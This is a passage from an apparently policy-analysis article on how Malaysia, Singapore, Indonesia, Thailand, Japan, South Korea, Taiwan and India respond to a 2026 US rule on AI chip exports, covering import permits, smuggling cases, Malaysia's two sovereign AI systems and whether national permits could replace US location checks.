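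| Someone sends it to Singapore | Required | Generally required |
| Someone sends it to China | Required | Required |

The Malaysian government can therefore use the permit to learn about exports by companies that follow the rules, but not to find out which servers are in the country. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani asked in parliament on December 1 how the United States expected Malaysia to enforce the new rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". Malaysia has asked Washington for a list of the importers, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

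Malaysia has also enforced its own controls. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that in October 2026, customs officers seized AI chips worth about 49.5 million ringgit (roughly US$12 million) while investigating a suspected smuggling syndicate at the country's main airport. At the average price Megaspeed paid, that would be about 350 chips. The seizure shows that customs can catch chips leaving the country, but the quantity is very small compared with the 136,000 chips Megaspeed imported.

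### "We cannot simply accuse"

Malaysia told its data centers to comply with the US rule almost as soon as BIS announced it. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the government planned to inform all 117 approved data center projects once it had the detailed requirements. Johari said he had not yet received evidence that the data centers' tenants had illegally reexported chips, and wanted to see shipping manifests before acting.

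A day later, a deputy minister said that Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal reexports with the help of customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The government has also asked data centers not to do business with the Megaspeed companies on the US blacklist.

Malaysia has a lot to lose, with 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 alone, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Banks were nervous even before BIS announced the rule, with banking executives saying that about half of the financing deals for planned data centers had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). On December 6, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim called the restrictions quite worrying but said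 the situation was under control, and he asked two ministers to assess the impact (Malaysiakini, 2026, *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*).

Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition under which American companies could export the chips they made in Malaysia only to the United States, The Straits Times reports. He would not accept a condition that kept Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market. The license requirement, however, covers advanced chips entering Malaysia, and BIS's summary contains no condition on chips made there. Anwar may have been describing other trade talks with Washington. His statement is therefore poor evidence of whether Malaysia would accept location checks on its servers.

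### One AI system for each superpower

Malaysia has considered buying Chinese chips for its own government. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei within about a day. By September 2026, Malaysia was again seriously evaluating Huawei hardware for a 2 billion ringgit project to give the country more control over its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) identifies the chip as the Ascend 910C, one of the models BIS had warned users about in May 2025.

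US Secretary of State Marco Rubio then called Anwar in late October and said that Washington wanted American companies to take part in the project. Malaysia is now preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The plan is plausible, but Malaysia has not yet firmly committed to it.

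According to 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report, the United States offered $50 million toward the second system, and Rubio proposed a group of companies led by IBM that includes Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. Rubio argued that Malaysia could make room for American companies just as it had let Huawei into a 5G network after first choosing the Swedish company Ericsson. Malaysian officials were unhappy with the request but planned to go along with it.

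The $50 million is about a tenth of the original project's budget. Even if Malaysia spent all of it on chips, it would get fewer than 1,500 at Megaspeed's average price.

US chip restrictions will reportedly not affect the American system. The simplest explanation is the exemption for companies with US headquarters, which would cover servers destined for Amazon or IBM. But the exemption requires reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so the US government could regularly receive information about hardware that holds Malaysian government data. If the servers went to the Malaysian government itself, the export would normally need a license, and BIS could attach conditions to the license.

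The Chinese system would not have to respond to American pings, but its operator would depend on Huawei for spare parts and updates, and BIS might treat its use of the chips as a violation of US law. The original plan was for a single platform to hold all government data, including classified information. Officials are now working out how the two systems would work together and which data each would hold. The project was meant to reduce Malaysia's dependence on foreigners, but it may leave the country dependent on two foreign suppliers, although neither could shut down everything.

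### Singapore prosecutes false statements

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it punishes companies that lie to get around them. In February 2025, its police and customs officers raided 22 locations, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving suppliers about who would end up with servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. The case involved about $390 million in transactions. Deceiving a supplier is an offense in Singapore whatever the servers contain, so prosecutors did not need to show a breach of US law.

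This approach depends on proving that someone lied, and the evidence may be in another country. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said that Singapore had asked Super Micro for help, received very little, and then told US officials about the difficulty. Singapore had also sought information from the United States for its Megaspeed investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

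That investigation ended without charges over the servers. Singapore gave Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information to the police and barred her from returning.

Singapore has been more open to US inspectors than its policy on foreign export controls might suggest. In June 2025, BIS officials checked goods, documents and end-use compliance at Megaspeed. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong reminded reporters of this visit after BIS announced the November rule, and said Singapore could facilitate further checks, as Tham (2026) reports in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Nvidia's audit later that year showed that the visit had not established where all of Megaspeed's chips were.

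Wong was less worried about chips that Singapore companies buy and send elsewhere. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue but only 1 percent of the chips in use, because most of the chips these companies buy never enter the country. A regulator who relied on sales records to track chips would therefore expect to find far more of them in Singapore than are there.

On November 17, Teo and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. The arrangements could include location checks, but the two governments have announced only that they will continue the discussion.

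### Indonesia and Thailand ask who uses the servers

Indonesia responded to the rule with a common position among its ministries, stronger supervision of data centers, and talks with the United States about licensing. Its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, urged data centers to know their customers and what those customers use the computing power for, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). Knowing how customers use the computing power requires more than checking where the servers are.

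Hafid also reassured the public that most AI services, including recommender systems, fall outside the rule. This is partly right, but the recommender exemption applies only to the requirement for data centers with Chinese customers. An Indonesian online shop that wants new AI chips for its product recommendations will still generally need a license because the chips are going to Indonesia.

Thai officials have been the most relaxed. Narit Therdsteerasukdi, who heads the Board of Investment, argued that more reporting would make the industry more transparent without causing problems for the honest projects his agency approves. He also noted that Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia face the same rule, and that the main digital investors in Thailand are American companies such as Google and Microsoft (bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026)).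 The exemption is available to those companies but not to Thai cloud companies. Narit's agency exists to attract investors, so his optimism is unsurprising.

Santitarn Sathirathai, an assistant minister at the finance ministry, expected chips to take somewhat longer to arrive. In posttoday's *สันติธาร ชี้สหรัฐคุมชิป AI* (2026), he also says that Thailand itself needs to know who owns each data center, whom it serves and how it uses the technology. A register of this information might have prompted questions about the Bangkok firm in the Super Micro case.

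In late November, Nvidia reportedly stopped shipments to all four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro told customers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to be delivered. For the moment, those customers could not get their orders even if their government had made a friendly statement or a license was possible.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each control exports under their own laws. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, after the United States asked its allies to support its restrictions on China. South Korea requires permits for strategic goods. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to a list of organizations that Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply with strategic goods.

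These laws apply when goods or technology leave the country. They do not require the owner of a server in Osaka to report regularly that it is still there. In October 2025, Japan and South Korea signed technology agreements with the United States that cover AI exports and the protection of sensitive technology. The agreements are broad enough to allow cooperation on location checks but do not commit either government to accept them.

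Japan has some experience with a stricter kind of tracking. Japanese manufacturers fit many advanced machine tools, which can also make weapons parts, with a device that detects relocation. If someone moves the machine, it locks until the manufacturer approves the new site. Japan would therefore struggle to argue that monitoring exported equipment is always wrong, but it could still object to an American check on servers in Japan, particularly one that could lock them.

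The rule's limit on Chinese cloud customers may concern Japan sooner. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Datasection, a Japanese company, was providing the Chinese company Tencent with computing power from thousands of Nvidia Blackwell chips, some of them in Osaka. About 330 B200s are enough to reach the new threshold. If the arrangement continues on that scale, it will need a US license by February 17, 2027, and BIS could ask for regular reports in return for the license.

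South Korea has learned how quickly US approval can change. Samsung and SK Hynix had accepted supervision under the validated end-user program, which let their chip factories in China receive American equipment without separate licenses. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw their validated end-user status at the end of the year, and it later approved a year's supply of equipment at a time instead.

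US export controls affect Taiwan mainly as a manufacturer. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. Under the November rule, they have fewer ways to show this if the chip's designer is in a place that needs a license for AI chips. A designer in Singapore may therefore find it harder than one in Japan to have an advanced chip made in Taiwan.

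India, which once had American guards around its Cray supercomputer, has recently moved closer to the United States. In a joint statement in February 2026, the two governments said they would greatly increase trade in GPUs and cooperate on export controls. The statement did not settle whether India would let the United States track the GPUs.

### Do checks keep the chips coming?

Singapore has offered to help with US checks, and Thai officials accept more reporting. Malaysia has told its data centers to comply with the US rule, which is not the same as accepting location checks. The best argument for accepting US checks is that a government has few other ways to keep its data centers supplied. American supporters of tracking also expect it to lead to fewer license refusals.

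The evidence for this is mixed. Singapore admitted BIS inspectors in June 2025, and Malaysia introduced its permit a month later, but BIS put both on the license list anyway. This may be because the risk of smuggling remained high. Checks might help individual companies get licenses even if they do not change their country's status. But a government asked to accept tracking would be wise to demand something specific in return, such as a deadline for license decisions.

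National checks would keep more of the records in each country and under its own law. But those records are poor, as Malaysia's request for a list of importers shows. Singapore can investigate false statements but needs documents from abroad to prove they are false. Indonesia and Thailand are only beginning to ask data centers for information about their customers.

Governments could avoid American pings altogether by buying Chinese chips, and Malaysia reportedly plans to do so for part of its needs. But Malaysia is also keeping American technology, and none of the other three Southeast Asian governments has responded to the November rule by announcing a switch to Huawei. A Chinese system is more useful as a reserve, or in negotiations with Washington, than as a quick replacement for every Nvidia server.

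### Could national permits replace US tracking?

Malaysia's current permit requirement could not replace US tracking, because it applies only when a chip is about to leave the country. To replace it, Malaysia would have to register each chip on arrival, record domestic sales, and check periodically that the chip was still there.

Malaysian officials could manage the inspections. Visiting all 117 approved data center projects twice a year would take 234 visits, or about one every working day. The US Commerce Department completed only 104 checks worldwide in the first year of its supercomputer program. But data center inspections would miss chips that go straight from a warehouse to China, so the officials would also need to know what importers had bought.

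BIS would also have to recognize the system, because a Malaysian permit does not remove the need for a US license, however careful the Malaysian authorities are. It could do so by exempting countries that run reliable checks and promise to report missing chips. Singapore, which already cooperates with US inspectors, would be a natural place to try this. To exempt Malaysia, BIS would have to trust a government it has just listed as a diversion risk and warned against tolerating evasion.

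For now, national permits are more likely to supply information to US regulators than to replace their checks. The US would also have to share information with the governments that issue the permits. If it gave Malaysia the list of importers that Malaysia wants, Malaysian officers could visit those companies under their own law and tell BIS which chips they could not find.
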